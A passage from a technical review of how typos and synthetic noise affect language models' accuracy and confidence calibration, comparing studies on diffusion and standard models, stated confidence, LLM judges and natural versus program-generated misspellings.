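| Emergency notes | 99.7 | 0.003 | 100 | 0.136 |

Neither source is consistently better. The accuracies differ too, because asking differently also changed the answers. On the emergency notes, the model's stated confidence averaged only about 0.86, although every answer was right. A severity curve based on stated percentages therefore isn't comparable with one based on token probabilities, even for the same model.

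The sources may also react differently to harder questions. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's difficulty as the share of other models that get it wrong. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, difficulty had a rank correlation of about 0.51 with semantic entropy and about 0.25 with the average entropy of the model's token predictions. If typos make a problem harder, we should expect agreement to react more than token probabilities.

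### Diffusion models and character swaps

Yadav and colleagues report the most detailed results on noise and confidence in generated answers. They compared two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and DREAM-7B, with two standard models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A standard model writes one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion model starts with all tokens hidden, predicts them all at once, keeps the most probable predictions, and repeats this for the rest until none are hidden. A token's confidence is its probability when the model keeps it.

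They used four operators (swapped neighbouring characters, neighbouring keys, inserted characters and deleted words) at severities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. Every damaged prompt has a clean counterpart. The main results are for LLaDA on 400 GSM8K arithmetic problems, with character swaps at a severity of 0.15:

| | Clean | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.560 | 0.373 |
| Average confidence | 0.988 | 0.982 |
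| ECE | 0.428 | 0.610 |
| AUROC | 0.666 | 0.575 |

LLaDA's accuracy fell by 0.187 and its average confidence by 0.006, only about 3% as much. For BERT on the Emotion messages, confidence fell about 18% as much as accuracy at the first noise level. LLaDA was also badly overconfident on clean text, where its confidence implied that about 1% of its answers were wrong and 44% actually were.

The ECE on damaged text is almost exactly the difference between average confidence and accuracy, as we would expect from a model that is overconfident throughout. Yadav and colleagues recomputed the ECE with six binning schemes and got 0.610 each time. Some of the lost accuracy may not be due to the model, since the swaps altered numerals in more than half of the problems, but that doesn't explain why its confidence barely changed.

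The fall in AUROC is a separate problem. On damaged prompts, LLaDA's average confidence was only 0.002 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Ranking answers by confidence was still slightly better than chance, but a user would need a threshold precise to the third decimal place to benefit from it.

The other models give a more mixed picture:

| Model | Type | AUROC, clean | AUROC, damaged | Errors with confidence above 0.95, clean | Same, damaged |
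|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | diffusion | 0.666 | 0.575 | 100% | 99% |
| DREAM-7B | diffusion | 0.565 | 0.540 | 78% | 18% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | standard | 0.741 | 0.628 | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | standard | 0.624 | 0.612 | 8% | 9% |

In Yadav and colleagues' results, noise lowered AUROC by an average of 0.058 for the two diffusion models and 0.063 for the two standard models, with the largest single loss for LLaMA-3. These figures don't support their conclusion that noise harms diffusion models' ranking of their answers more than standard models'. The diffusion models ranked their answers worse under noise because they already ranked them worse on clean text. With 400 problems, LLaMA-3's lead over LLaDA on noisy text (0.053) isn't statistically significant, though its lead over DREAM is.

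They also write that the confidence of diffusion models stays near its maximum under noise, which is true of LLaDA but not of DREAM. The share of DREAM's errors with a confidence above 0.95 dropped from 78% to 18%. LLaMA-3's confidence was less extreme, but it was still poorly calibrated. On the damaged problems, its accuracy was 0.315 and its average confidence about 0.89, for an ECE of 0.576, nearly as bad as LLaDA's.

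LLaDA's confidence may be high because it silently repairs the damaged prompt into a coherent problem and solves that one. Its confidence would then reflect whether the solution is consistent rather than whether it read the problem correctly. To test this, Yadav and colleagues took problems that LLaDA and LLaMA-3 had confidently got wrong and asked each model to rewrite them without errors and solve them again. The rewritten problems contained 74% of the original numerals for LLaDA and 69% for LLaMA-3. Both models then reached the right answer about 23% of the time and repeated their earlier mistake about 27% of the time.

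The two models therefore seem about equally good at reading damaged text, but LLaDA's average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.983, compared with 0.887 for LLaMA-3. LLaMA-3 may simply be less confident in general, since its confidence in its right answers was only 0.901. Yadav and colleagues instead interpret its lower confidence in wrong answers as a sign that its confidence responds to the damage.

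### Better calibration with the same ranking

Yadav and colleagues tried several ways to improve LLaDA's confidence on the damaged problems. The table shows the results for the same 400 answers, 37% of which were correct.

| Source of confidence | Extra answers generated | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0.610 | 0.575 |
| Token probabilities with temperature scaling | 0 | 0.133 | 0.575 |
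| Corruption detector | 0 | 0.012 | 0.533 |
| Readout of the model's internal state | 0 | 0.123 | 0.665 |
| Agreement | 1 | 0.394 | 0.711 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.286 | 0.771 |
| Agreement | 10 | 0.117 | 0.842 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.373 | 0.791 |

Temperature scaling removed more than three-quarters of the calibration error but did not change the AUROC, because this version rescales the single confidence attached to each answer and so can't change the answers' order. It also cut the share of LLaDA's errors with confidence above 0.95 from 99.2% to 0.4%. The rescaled confidence is no better for deciding which answers to check, though someone who looked only at the ECE or the extreme confidences would think the problem mostly solved.

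The best temperature was at the limit of the range they searched, probably because dividing the log-odds of a confidence by a temperature moves it towards 0.5 but never past it. If the method worked this way, LLaDA's average confidence couldn't fall below 0.5, and with an accuracy of 0.372 the ECE couldn't fall below 0.128, which is close to the reported 0.133. On clean text, where accuracy was above 0.5, the same kind of correction lowered the ECE from 0.410 to 0.015.

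The corruption detector, a simple classifier that takes LLaDA's internal state as input, is the most extreme case. It distinguishes clean prompts from damaged ones almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.99). Used as a confidence score, it had the lowest ECE in the table but ranked the answers barely better than chance. All the test prompts were damaged, so the detector probably gave nearly all of them a similar score, close to the overall accuracy. It would then be almost equivalent to the constant confidence discussed earlier, which is well calibrated but useless for choosing between answers.

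AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a score that describes only the question can still rank answers if some questions are harder than others. In one of Yadav and colleagues' tests, a readout that saw only the damaged prompt, without any answer, reached an AUROC of 0.647. They argue that the detector had to fail because its score is the same for every answer to a question, but it more likely failed because it measures whether a prompt is damaged, which is a weak indicator of whether the model can still solve it.

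Agreement was the most effective source for ranking. One extra answer raised the AUROC to 0.711, and ten raised it to 0.842 and lowered the ECE to 0.117. Although all the samples shared the same damaged prompt, LLaDA's wrong answers evidently varied more than its right ones. Taking the majority answer instead of the first raised accuracy from 37.2% to 41.5% but lowered the AUROC to 0.778. The drop makes sense because the vote corrects errors where the first answer disagreed with the rest, which are the easiest to detect.

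The readout in the table, which they propose, is a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal state at the answer tokens whether the answer is right. It is meant for cases where generating extra answers takes too much compute. If a user accepts only the more confident half of the answers, 50.5% of those are correct with the readout and 42.5% with token probabilities. But the readout needs labelled examples from each new task, and it improved the ranking on only five of the eleven tasks they tried. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, it lowered the AUROC by 0.070.

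They also trained LLaDA to give the same predictions on damaged text as on clean text, and write that this recovers accuracy but not ranking. Accuracy rose from 37.2% to 40.5%, but AUROC also rose, from 0.575 to 0.637. For a closely related training method with nearly the same AUROC, the 95% interval for its improvement ran from −0.015 to 0.134. The training may well have improved the ranking, but 400 problems are too few to tell.

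### Four severities and four noise seeds

LLaDA's AUROC was 0.666 on clean text and 0.627, 0.614, 0.575 and 0.671 at severities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. It fell at each severity up to 0.15, but at 0.30 it was slightly higher than on clean text.

Chance could account for the decline. With 400 problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC at severity 0.15 runs from 0.517 to 0.633, which includes both of the values at milder severities. The result also varies with the noise seed. When Yadav and colleagues repeated the test at 0.15 with three more seeds, the AUROC averaged 0.600 over all four seeds, and one seed gave 0.626. That is nearly the same as the single value at 0.05, so changing the seed can shift the AUROC about as much as tripling the severity appeared to.

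The rise in AUROC at severity 0.30 is harder to dismiss, since 0.671 is above the interval for 0.15. However, accuracy keeps falling with severity, so the estimate at 0.30 rests on fewer right answers and is less precise. There may also be a real effect, because AUROC depends on which answers are still right. At high severity, those could be mainly answers to short problems whose numbers survived. If LLaDA was more confident on these problems, its AUROC would rise without the model getting better at detecting damage. Comparing AUROC on short and long problems, with several seeds at every severity, would help settle this.

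Yadav and colleagues report ECE only for clean text and a severity of 0.15, so they don't give a full calibration curve. If LLaDA's confidence stayed near 0.98 at a severity of 0.30, its ECE must have risen further as accuracy fell, even though its AUROC improved. Plotting only ECE or only AUROC would then mislead readers about whether its confidence had become more useful.

The operators are also hard to rank. At the same nominal severity, the AUROC was 0.575 for swaps, 0.589 for deleted words, 0.613 for neighbouring keys and 0.652 for inserted characters. The last three figures come from only 200 problems each, and the differences are about the size of the sampling error.

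### Smaller effects with mild noise in French

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) come closer to a calibration curve, though with only two noise levels. They removed apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai") or accents ("ecole" for "école"), or added keyboard typos, in French questions from seven tasks. The low level alters 5% of words and the high level 10%, with half those rates for apostrophes. The high level keeps every edit from the low one. Each question has fixed answer options, and they computed confidence by averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option and converting the averages to probabilities with a softmax.

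| Model | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, high (%) | ECE, clean | ECE, low | ECE, high | Multiclass Brier score, clean | Same, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 72.2 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.370 | 0.388 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4 | 77.1 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.060 | 0.314 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7 | 80.0 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.276 | 0.289 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4 | 61.1 | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.242 | 0.597 | 0.608 |
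| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9 | 74.7 | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.168 | 0.394 | 0.407 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7 | 78.0 | 0.164 | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.368 | 0.379 |

The Brier score got worse at each level for all six models, but ECE had no consistent trend. For Gemma-3-4B, accuracy fell by 1.3 points and ECE rose by only 0.2 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its confidence fell by about 1.1 points, or four-fifths of the fall in accuracy. The corresponding share for the two larger Gemma models is about 70%. These shares are rough, because the changes are small and none of the falls in Gemma's accuracy was statistically significant, but they are far above LLaDA's 3%.

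Pooled results can hide larger changes at particular confidence levels. Qwen3-14B's overall ECE was slightly lower at the high noise level than on clean text. But among answers with confidence between 0.4 and 0.5, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 33.6%, while average confidence stayed at about 46%. For most of the answers that changed from right to wrong, the model's top two options had been close on clean text.

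A temperature fitted on clean text reduced ECE for every model at both noise levels, for example from 0.242 to 0.056 for Gemma-3-4B at the high level. Most of Gemma's overconfidence was already present on clean text, as with BERT on QNLI and AG-News. Running a spelling checker before the model and applying the same temperature afterwards gave a better Brier score than either step alone.

### Stated confidence in frontier models

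These studies test small open-weight models. People mostly use larger commercial models, where a stated percentage is often the only practical measure of confidence available from a single answer. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure the stated confidence of current frontier models under random typos across a full range of severities, though existing work covers parts of the question.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, to answer 200 clean multiple-choice questions and state a probability for each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options with a confidence of 0.25.

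That comparison is only weak evidence of poor calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.60 scores 0.24, which is worse than the guesser. The skill score from the previous section accounts for this. A human volunteer scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for Gemini. Their skill scores are about 0.50 for the volunteer and 0.28 for Gemini, so the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative.

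Stated confidence seems to adjust too little to difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If typos only make questions harder, overconfidence should grow with their severity. But typos are often easier to detect than ordinary difficulty, and a model could state lower confidence when they appear.

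In the closest work on typos, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) searched for typos and other changes that lowered the stated confidence of older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They showed that stated confidence can be manipulated, but they looked for drops in confidence, whereas the main worry with random typos is that confidence stays high when accuracy falls.

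Filling the gap would not be very expensive. ffrench-Constant and colleagues made about 9,000 model calls in total, so testing one corruption operator at five severity levels would take about 45,000 more. The program should corrupt only the question, because typos in the instructions for stating a confidence could change the stated number for reasons unrelated to the question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence was less robust to rewording the request for a confidence (average robustness score 0.913) than to rewording the request for an answer (0.986).

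### Testing whether a judge responds to noise

Language models also act as judges that label data or grade other models' answers, often with few trusted labels to check them against. Khomiakov and Frellsen propose a test to run before relying on such a judge. The researcher adds increasing amounts of noise to the input, measures the judge's accuracy several times at each level, and fits a straight line to the results. The judge passes if the slope is negative and statistically significant, because a judge whose accuracy doesn't fall as noise increases probably wasn't using the input.

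They tested GPT-5-mini with 20 worked examples in each prompt and five repetitions per noise level. It passed on all four text datasets:

| Dataset | Change in accuracy from no noise to the maximum (fitted line) |
|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | −21 points |
| Financial PhraseBank (sentences from financial news) | −37 points |
| Yelp (restaurant and shop reviews) | −41 points |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | −42 points |

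Text length is a more likely explanation than the number of classes for why IMDB declined least, because reviewers usually express their verdict several times in a full review but may do so only once in a single sentence. SST-2 also has two classes, and it declined the most.

Adding random noise to tables of numbers gave very different results. Accuracy fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification tasks, and the equivalent measure fell on five of 21 regression tasks. Each task had two tests, with different kinds of noise, and 17 of the 49 classification tasks declined in only one test. Each test had a 5% false alarm rate, so some of those 17 declines are probably due to chance.

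A judge can use the evidence and still fail the test. The noise affected only numeric columns, so the judge could still use the others, and a judge that scores near chance on clean data has little accuracy to lose. Median accuracy on clean data was lower for the tasks where noise had no clear effect (0.618) than for the rest (0.691), but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

The test doesn't use confidence, despite the word "calibration" in the paper's title. LLaDA would probably pass it on GSM8K because its accuracy falls steadily as severity increases, even though its confidence was almost the same at severity 0.15 as on clean text. A researcher could fit the same line to average confidence minus accuracy at each severity level. A significant upward slope would mean that the judge becomes more overconfident as its input gets worse.

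### When typos seemed to help

A severity level describes what a program did to the text, and a higher level doesn't always make the task harder for a particular model. In one small experiment, researchers added typos to BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at rates of up to 16%. Claude Opus's accuracy fell by 9%, as expected, but the smaller Claude Haiku's accuracy rose by 22%.

Both models wrote shorter answers as the typo rate rose, which counts against the researchers' first explanation for the effect, that hard-to-read text makes Haiku work harder. The effect appeared in two versions of Haiku but in none of the small models they tried from other developers. It also disappeared on two other benchmarks, where typos lowered Haiku's accuracy.

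Haiku's accuracy rose with the typo rate because of how the grading program worked. The models often wrote several blocks of code in one answer, and the program graded only the last. With more typos, Haiku switched to writing a single block in about 20% of cases, so the program graded all the code in those answers. When the researchers graded every block, Haiku's accuracy no longer rose with the typo rate.

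A faulty grading program would also distort a calibration curve. Changes to the grading program alone raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%. If Haiku had stated a confidence of 0.80 for every answer, those changes would have lowered its ECE from 0.49 to 0.27. Classifiers don't have this problem, because nobody has to extract their answers from free text.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues score a reply with no usable answer as a random choice among the four options, with a confidence of 0.25. This prevents a model from improving its score by refusing hard questions. But these random choices are right about a quarter of the time, so they count as perfectly calibrated. If heavy corruption led a model to ask what the user meant in half of its replies, its measured ECE could fall sharply for that reason alone. A severity curve for generated answers should therefore include the share of replies without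 a usable answer at each level, and someone should read a sample of the graded replies from both ends of the severity scale.

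## Whether synthetic noise represents natural misspellings

Most of the results so far come from program-generated errors. People make different errors, so a severity curve for random letter swaps may not describe what happens when users misspell words. Sperduti and Moreo (2026), in *Misspellings in natural language processing*, distinguish three kinds of misspelling. Synthetic misspellings come from a program's rules, and natural ones come from people's own writing. Hybrid ones are people's misspellings that a program inserts into other texts, choosing which words to misspell and how many.

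Sperduti and Moreo point out that any misspelling a program generates could plausibly occur naturally. A hurried reviewer could also type "sueprb", for example. But a program can misrepresent natural misspellings by getting wrong how often each error occurs, in which words, and together with which other errors.

### How people's errors differ from random edits

The largest collection of natural misspellings comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and revise code and its documentation. Hagiwara and Mita (2019), in *GitHub Typo Corpus*, searched it for revisions whose description contained the word "typo" and kept 353,055 edits, 96% of them in English. Seven of the ten most frequent English corrections add a single character that the writer had left out (s, e, r, t, i, n or a space), and the other three remove an extra one (s, e or a space). No substitution is in the top ten, but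 substitutions aren't necessarily rare, because they are spread over 650 possible pairs of letters, while omitted letters are spread over only 26.

In a sample of 142 English typo corrections, 39% concerned spelling, 11% punctuation, and 11% capitals or spacing. Most of the others concerned grammar or word choice, such as a wrong preposition. The sample is small and comes from programmers, but it suggests that a suite with only letter operators leaves out over half of what people correct as typos.

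Studies of typing have found that people rarely get the first letter of a word wrong and make more errors towards the middle and end, whereas a uniform random edit to a five-letter word falls on the first letter one time in five. People also make more errors in longer words, a pattern that per-character noise partly reproduces and per-word noise doesn't.

These patterns describe slips, where the writer knows the spelling but hits the wrong key. Other errors come from not knowing the spelling. They often follow the sound of the word, as in "seperate" and "definately", or apply a rule where it doesn't hold, as in "trys" for "tries", one of Hagiwara and Mita's examples. A random edit seldom produces these. Sound-based errors also occur in Japanese, which people type by sound while the software proposes the characters, so a wrong choice gives a correctly written word with an unrelated meaning.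 In Hagiwara and Mita's example, the writer wanted "futta", the word for a page footer, but ended up with characters for a verb that sounds the same and means "fell". Hagiwara and Mita don't count sound-based errors separately, so their corpus doesn't show how common these errors are.

People also tend to repeat the same misspellings, whereas random edits rarely do. Inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping a single letter can turn "superb" into 337 different strings, so ten such words have more possible misspellings than the 3,212 single-word entries in Wikipedia's list of common misspellings. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2007 study of emails, text messages and call-centre logs, which found that abbreviations were consistent and that users repeated their own errors. They also review work on guessing a writer's first language from their English, in which spelling errors alone were very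 informative. Natural errors therefore cluster by writer. A researcher who bootstraps over naturally misspelt messages should resample writers, because 500 messages from 50 people contain less independent information than 500 messages from 500 people.

Some misspellings are deliberate, such as "goooood" written for emphasis in a review. Sperduti and Moreo report a suggestion that models handle such spellings fairly well because writers use them consistently to mark sentiment. Treating these spellings as damage would be a mistake, since they make the right answer easier to find.

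The overall rate of misspellings is the hardest property to imitate. Sperduti and Moreo state that there are no generally agreed statistics, since the rate depends on the type of text and on what counts as a misspelling. The rate of unknown words is a rough substitute. One study they cite found that it tends to fall as texts become more carefully edited, from tweets through comments, forums, blogs and Wikipedia to the British National Corpus, a collection of mostly published English. Hagiwara and Mita report that spelling makes up between 9% and 13% of all errors in three collections of learners' English, but that is a share of errors rather than of words. Collections of misspelt text can't be used to estimate the rate either, because their makers keep only texts with errors.

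### Misspellings that models have seen before

A common misspelling has probably appeared many times in a model's training data, usually in contexts that make the intended word obvious. The model can therefore learn that "definately" means "definitely" as it learns any other word. The string "defknitely" has probably appeared far less often. The tokenizer may also split a common misspelling into fewer pieces than a rare one. Training data may well include Wikipedia's list too, since it is a public web page that pairs each misspelling with its correction.

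Natural misspellings could affect calibration differently from random edits in two ways. If the model interprets a familiar misspelling correctly, its accuracy and confidence don't change, and the severity curve is flatter than for random edits. But people also write real words by mistake, such as "want" for "what", and the model may then misinterpret the sentence without becoming less confident, as with "fillet" for "filled". Spelling checkers that look up one word at a time can't catch these real-word errors, so they should be more common in edited text than random edits would suggest, and the errors left after a spelling check are not a random sample of those people make. Hagiwara and Mita ran Aspell, a standard spelling checker, on their sample, and it recovered only 64% of the spelling errors.

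Older models, at least, don't necessarily represent familiar misspellings well. Sperduti and Moreo describe a test of two French versions of BERT on 100 natural misspellings from each of three sources. The average cosine similarity between the misspelt and correct words was 0.39 for medical texts, 0.27 for emails and 0.19 for legal texts.

A direct test of familiarity would pair each listed misspelling with an unlisted one of the same word, made with the same type of edit and split into the same number of tokens. If models did better on the listed misspellings, the most likely reason would be that those misspellings had appeared in their training data.

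### MulTypo: imitating the typist

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a program called MulTypo that imitates people's slips in 12 languages. The paper appeared in October 2025, and they presented it at the ACL conference in 2026. The user sets a typo rate, and the program multiplies it by the number of words to get the number of typos. It then repeats four steps:

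1. It draws a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length. In the film review, "superb" has a 12% chance of being the first word drawn and "me" has a 7% chance.
2. It draws a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with the others evenly spaced between. In "superb", the final "b" is twice as likely as the "u".
3. It draws an operation. Insertion has a probability of 15.25%, because a study of keystroke logs found it less common, and replacement, deletion and swapping have 28.25% each.
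4. It halves the word's weight, which spreads the typos over the text.

The keyboard limits what each operation can do. A replacement must be the key directly to the left or right, and the program has a separate layout for each language. A swap must involve one letter from each hand, since such swaps tend to happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. Three of the nine swaps in the heavily damaged film review break this rule: the right hand types both letters in "actnig" and "deelpy", and the left hand types both in "wsa". The program also leaves numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or as words, which Zhao and colleagues admit makes the noise slightly less realistic.

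MulTypo imitates typing errors but not spelling errors. It can produce "recieve" by swapping "e" and "i", because they are typed with different hands. It can't produce "seperate" in one step, because "e" isn't next to "a" on the keyboard. It also assumes a physical keyboard. On a phone, automatic correction removes many nonsense words and sometimes inserts the wrong real word, so text typed on phones probably contains a different mix of errors.

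To test MulTypo's realism, Zhao and colleagues showed people 30 damaged sentences in their chosen language, 15 from MulTypo and 15 from a program that applies the same four operations without regard to the keyboard. At least 15 participants per language judged whether the typos in each sentence looked natural. In English, participants accepted an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences and 4.8 of the 15 from the other program. They accepted significantly more MulTypo sentences in 11 of the 12 languages. In Arabic they accepted slightly fewer, 6.0 against 6.6, but the difference wasn't significant.

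The result shows that accounting for the keyboard makes synthetic typos more believable, but not that they match real ones, because none of the sentences contained typos that people had made. If participants had accepted 14 of 15 naturally misspelt sentences, a score of 10 for synthetic ones would look much less impressive. The typo rates were also very high, at 10%, 40% and 70%, and participants accepted a smaller share of sentences as the rate rose. Some participants knew the language only at a basic level, including nine of the 15 for Georgian.

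### MulTypo's effect on accuracy

Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo to test 18 open models from three families. Half were base models, and the other half were instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The tasks were natural language inference, two sets of multiple-choice questions, school arithmetic and translation. The table shows the instruction-tuned models' average score at a typo rate of 10%, with the relative change from clean text.

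| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1B, 4B, 12B) | 21.5 (−9.9%) | 48.5 (−5.7%) | 59.1 (−3.7%) |
| OLMo (1B, 7B, 13B) | 16.3 (−9.5%) | 29.2 (−7.9%) | 36.8 (−4.3%) |
| Qwen (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 27.9 (−5.7%) | 44.5 (−8.2%) | 47.2 (−5.7%) |

Larger models lost a smaller share of their score in the Gemma and OLMo families, but in Qwen the smallest and largest models lost the same share. Arithmetic scores fell most, even though the program changed only words and left the numbers intact. At a typo rate of 40%, the instruction-trained Gemma models dropped from about 48% to 33% on arithmetic. Inference between sentences was the most robust task, and Qwen's score on it hardly changed at a typo rate of 10%. Instruction training raised scores on clean text, but neither it nor adding more worked examples to the prompt made the models more robust.

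The losses also differed between languages. At 10%, Qwen lost 17.5% of its score in Bengali and Gemma lost 11.9% in Russian. Qwen lost 5.6% in English and less than that in French, German, Russian and Arabic, which contradicts Zhao and colleagues' statement that English was consistently the most robust language.

These results include accuracy but not confidence, and a calibration curve needs both. They do show that an English typo suite can't stand in for tests in other languages.

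### A comparison with Wikipedia edits

Zhao and colleagues also compared MulTypo with hybrid noise. They made this noise by taking word pairs from WikiTypos, a collection of edits from Wikipedia's revision history, and inserting the original errors into the test items. They tested one model, Gemma-3-4B, in four languages. The average below covers all five tasks.

| Typo rate | Measure | Random typos | Wikipedia edits | MulTypo |
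|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | average score | 49.8 | 51.4 | 53.0 |
| 40% | average score | 40.3 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| 70% | average score | 32.7 | 32.2 | 41.0 |
| 10% | arithmetic only | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | arithmetic only | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | arithmetic only | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

They conclude that MulTypo's effect generally lies between those of random typos and Wikipedia edits, but in their figures it does so in only two of the 15 combinations of task and typo rate. In 13 of the 15, the model scored higher with MulTypo than with the Wikipedia edits. The random typos, which people had found much less natural, came closer to the effect of the Wikipedia edits than MulTypo did in 11 of the 15.

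Part of the gap may arise because MulTypo protects numbers. If the other two kinds of noise damaged them, that would explain much of the difference in arithmetic at 70%. But at that rate, MulTypo was also about five points milder on the other four tasks. Another reason is that WikiTypos includes edits that replaced a word with one of a different meaning, which can change the right answer. The comparison therefore can't establish how realistic MulTypo's effect on models is, but it shows that noise can look natural to people without affecting a model the way recorded errors do.

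### Which kind does more harm

Most studies in Sperduti and Moreo's survey that compare synthetic noise with natural or hybrid misspellings found the synthetic noise more harmful. Belinkov and Bisk (2018) found this for machine translation, using hybrid misspellings taken from Wikipedia edits and the corrected work of language learners. The 2007 study of emails and messages found the same for text classifiers.

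Ravichander and colleagues (2021) used the most careful design. They asked people to retype the questions of a question-answering test without correcting their mistakes, which gave natural errors in the same questions, with known answers. Synthetic noise was slightly more harmful on average than these natural errors. However, people who retype a question can see the correct spelling, so they make typing slips but few errors from not knowing how to spell a word. Reading the questions aloud for people to type would capture both kinds of error.

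Natural noise sometimes does more harm than synthetic noise, so a developer cannot safely treat synthetic results as a pessimistic estimate. At a typo rate of 70%, the Wikipedia edits did more harm than random typos on four of Zhao and colleagues' five tasks. In the retyping study, the most harmful natural noise came from speech recognition, which typically produces wrong words instead of misspelt ones. Even where natural errors reduce accuracy less than synthetic ones, they could harm calibration more if they also reduce the model's confidence less.

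### Does training on synthetic noise help with natural errors?

Another way to check whether two kinds of noise are alike is to train a model on one and test it on the other. In machine translation, Belinkov and Bisk found that training on synthetic noise helped little with natural errors, but Karpukhin and colleagues (2019) found that it did help. Both studies tested on hybrid misspellings, made by inserting recorded errors into clean sentences.

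The most likely explanation is the choice of operators. Sperduti and Moreo list four for Belinkov and Bisk: swapping two adjacent letters, shuffling the inner letters, shuffling all the letters, and hitting a nearby key. The first three only rearrange a word's letters. A model trained on them can learn to ignore letter order, which doesn't help with "accomodate", where an "m" is missing, or "seperate", where an "e" has replaced an "a". Karpukhin and colleagues' noise included deleted and substituted letters as well as swaps, so a model trained on it has to recognise words with missing or wrong letters, as it would with natural misspellings. The GitHub corpus supports this explanation, since its ten most frequent English corrections all add or remove a character rather than rearrange a word.

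Heigold and colleagues (2018) trained separate models on clean text, scrambled words, text with 10% of adjacent letters swapped, and text with 10% of letters replaced. All the models did noticeably worse on kinds of noise they hadn't trained on, which is further evidence that the match between operators matters. If training on swaps doesn't carry over even to other synthetic noise, we shouldn't expect it to carry over to misspellings.

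These results concern translation quality. Yadav and colleagues give a partial answer for confidence. They fitted a readout on clean and letter-swapped problems to estimate from the model's internal state whether an answer is right, and applied it to other kinds of corruption without refitting. It raised AUROC from 0.613 to 0.740 for neighbouring-key errors and from 0.652 to 0.759 for inserted characters. For deleted words, the gain of 0.035 wasn't significant. The readout therefore carried over from swaps to other letter damage, but not clearly to missing words.

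### Confidence under recorded misspellings

Yadav and colleagues also made the most direct comparison of how the two kinds of noise affect confidence. Their test with misspellings from Wikipedia's list changed 15.9% of the words in LLaDA's arithmetic problems. This noise was hybrid because the program chose which words to misspell.

| Input to LLaDA | Accuracy | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, readout |
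|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.560 | 0.666 | |
| Recorded misspellings | 0.765 | 0.633 | 0.781 |
| Letter swaps | 0.373 | 0.575 | 0.665 |

Swaps appeared to reduce the model's ability to rank its answers nearly three times as much as misspellings did (0.091 versus 0.033), but this comparison has several problems.

LLaDA was more accurate on misspelled problems than on clean ones, which suggests that the set-ups don't match. Yadav and colleagues state that both noisy runs used the same protocol, with 400 test problems each, and don't comment on the discrepancy. The misspelling run may have allowed longer answers, used different problems or graded answers differently. Elsewhere they suggest that a small generation budget made their ranking on clean text worse than another study's, so a different budget could affect AUROC as well as accuracy.

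A rough estimate of the ECE, which they don't report for misspellings, suggests the same. If LLaDA's average confidence stayed at about 0.98, its ECE would be at least 0.98 − 0.765, or about 0.22, and exactly that difference if the model was overconfident in every confidence bin. Its ECE on clean problems was 0.43, so misspelling a sixth of the words would have halved the calibration error, which is hardly believable. The 0.666 is therefore probably the wrong baseline for the 0.633, and the true fall is unknown. Rerunning the clean problems with the misspelling run's settings would give the right baseline.

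Numerals are a separate confound, because the swaps altered some of them and the misspellings altered none. Yadav and colleagues partly address this. In the 46% of swapped problems that kept every numeral intact, AUROC was 0.550, still below the 0.633 for misspellings. This suggests that altered numerals aren't the reason for the lower AUROC under swaps. But there are only about 184 such problems, and if the model got 37% of them right, the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.64. Swaps and misspellings may also differ in how much they damage the text.

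Even without these problems, the differences are small for a sample of 400 items. With 306 right answers and 94 wrong ones, the AUROC for misspellings has a standard error of about 0.034 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.70, which includes the values for both clean text and swaps.

A better experiment would corrupt the same words in two ways, using the recorded misspellings in one version of each problem and random edits of the same size in the other. With the same model settings and a run on the uncorrupted problems for comparison, any difference in confidence between the two versions would come from the kind of error. The paper would need to report average confidence and accuracy as well as AUROC.

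Yadav and colleagues found that the readout ranked answers better than token probabilities did under both kinds of noise, by 0.148 for recorded misspellings and 0.090 for synthetic swaps. This comparison doesn't depend on the clean baseline. The better source of confidence was therefore the same for synthetic and recorded errors, although the size of its advantage differed.

### The case for synthetic noise

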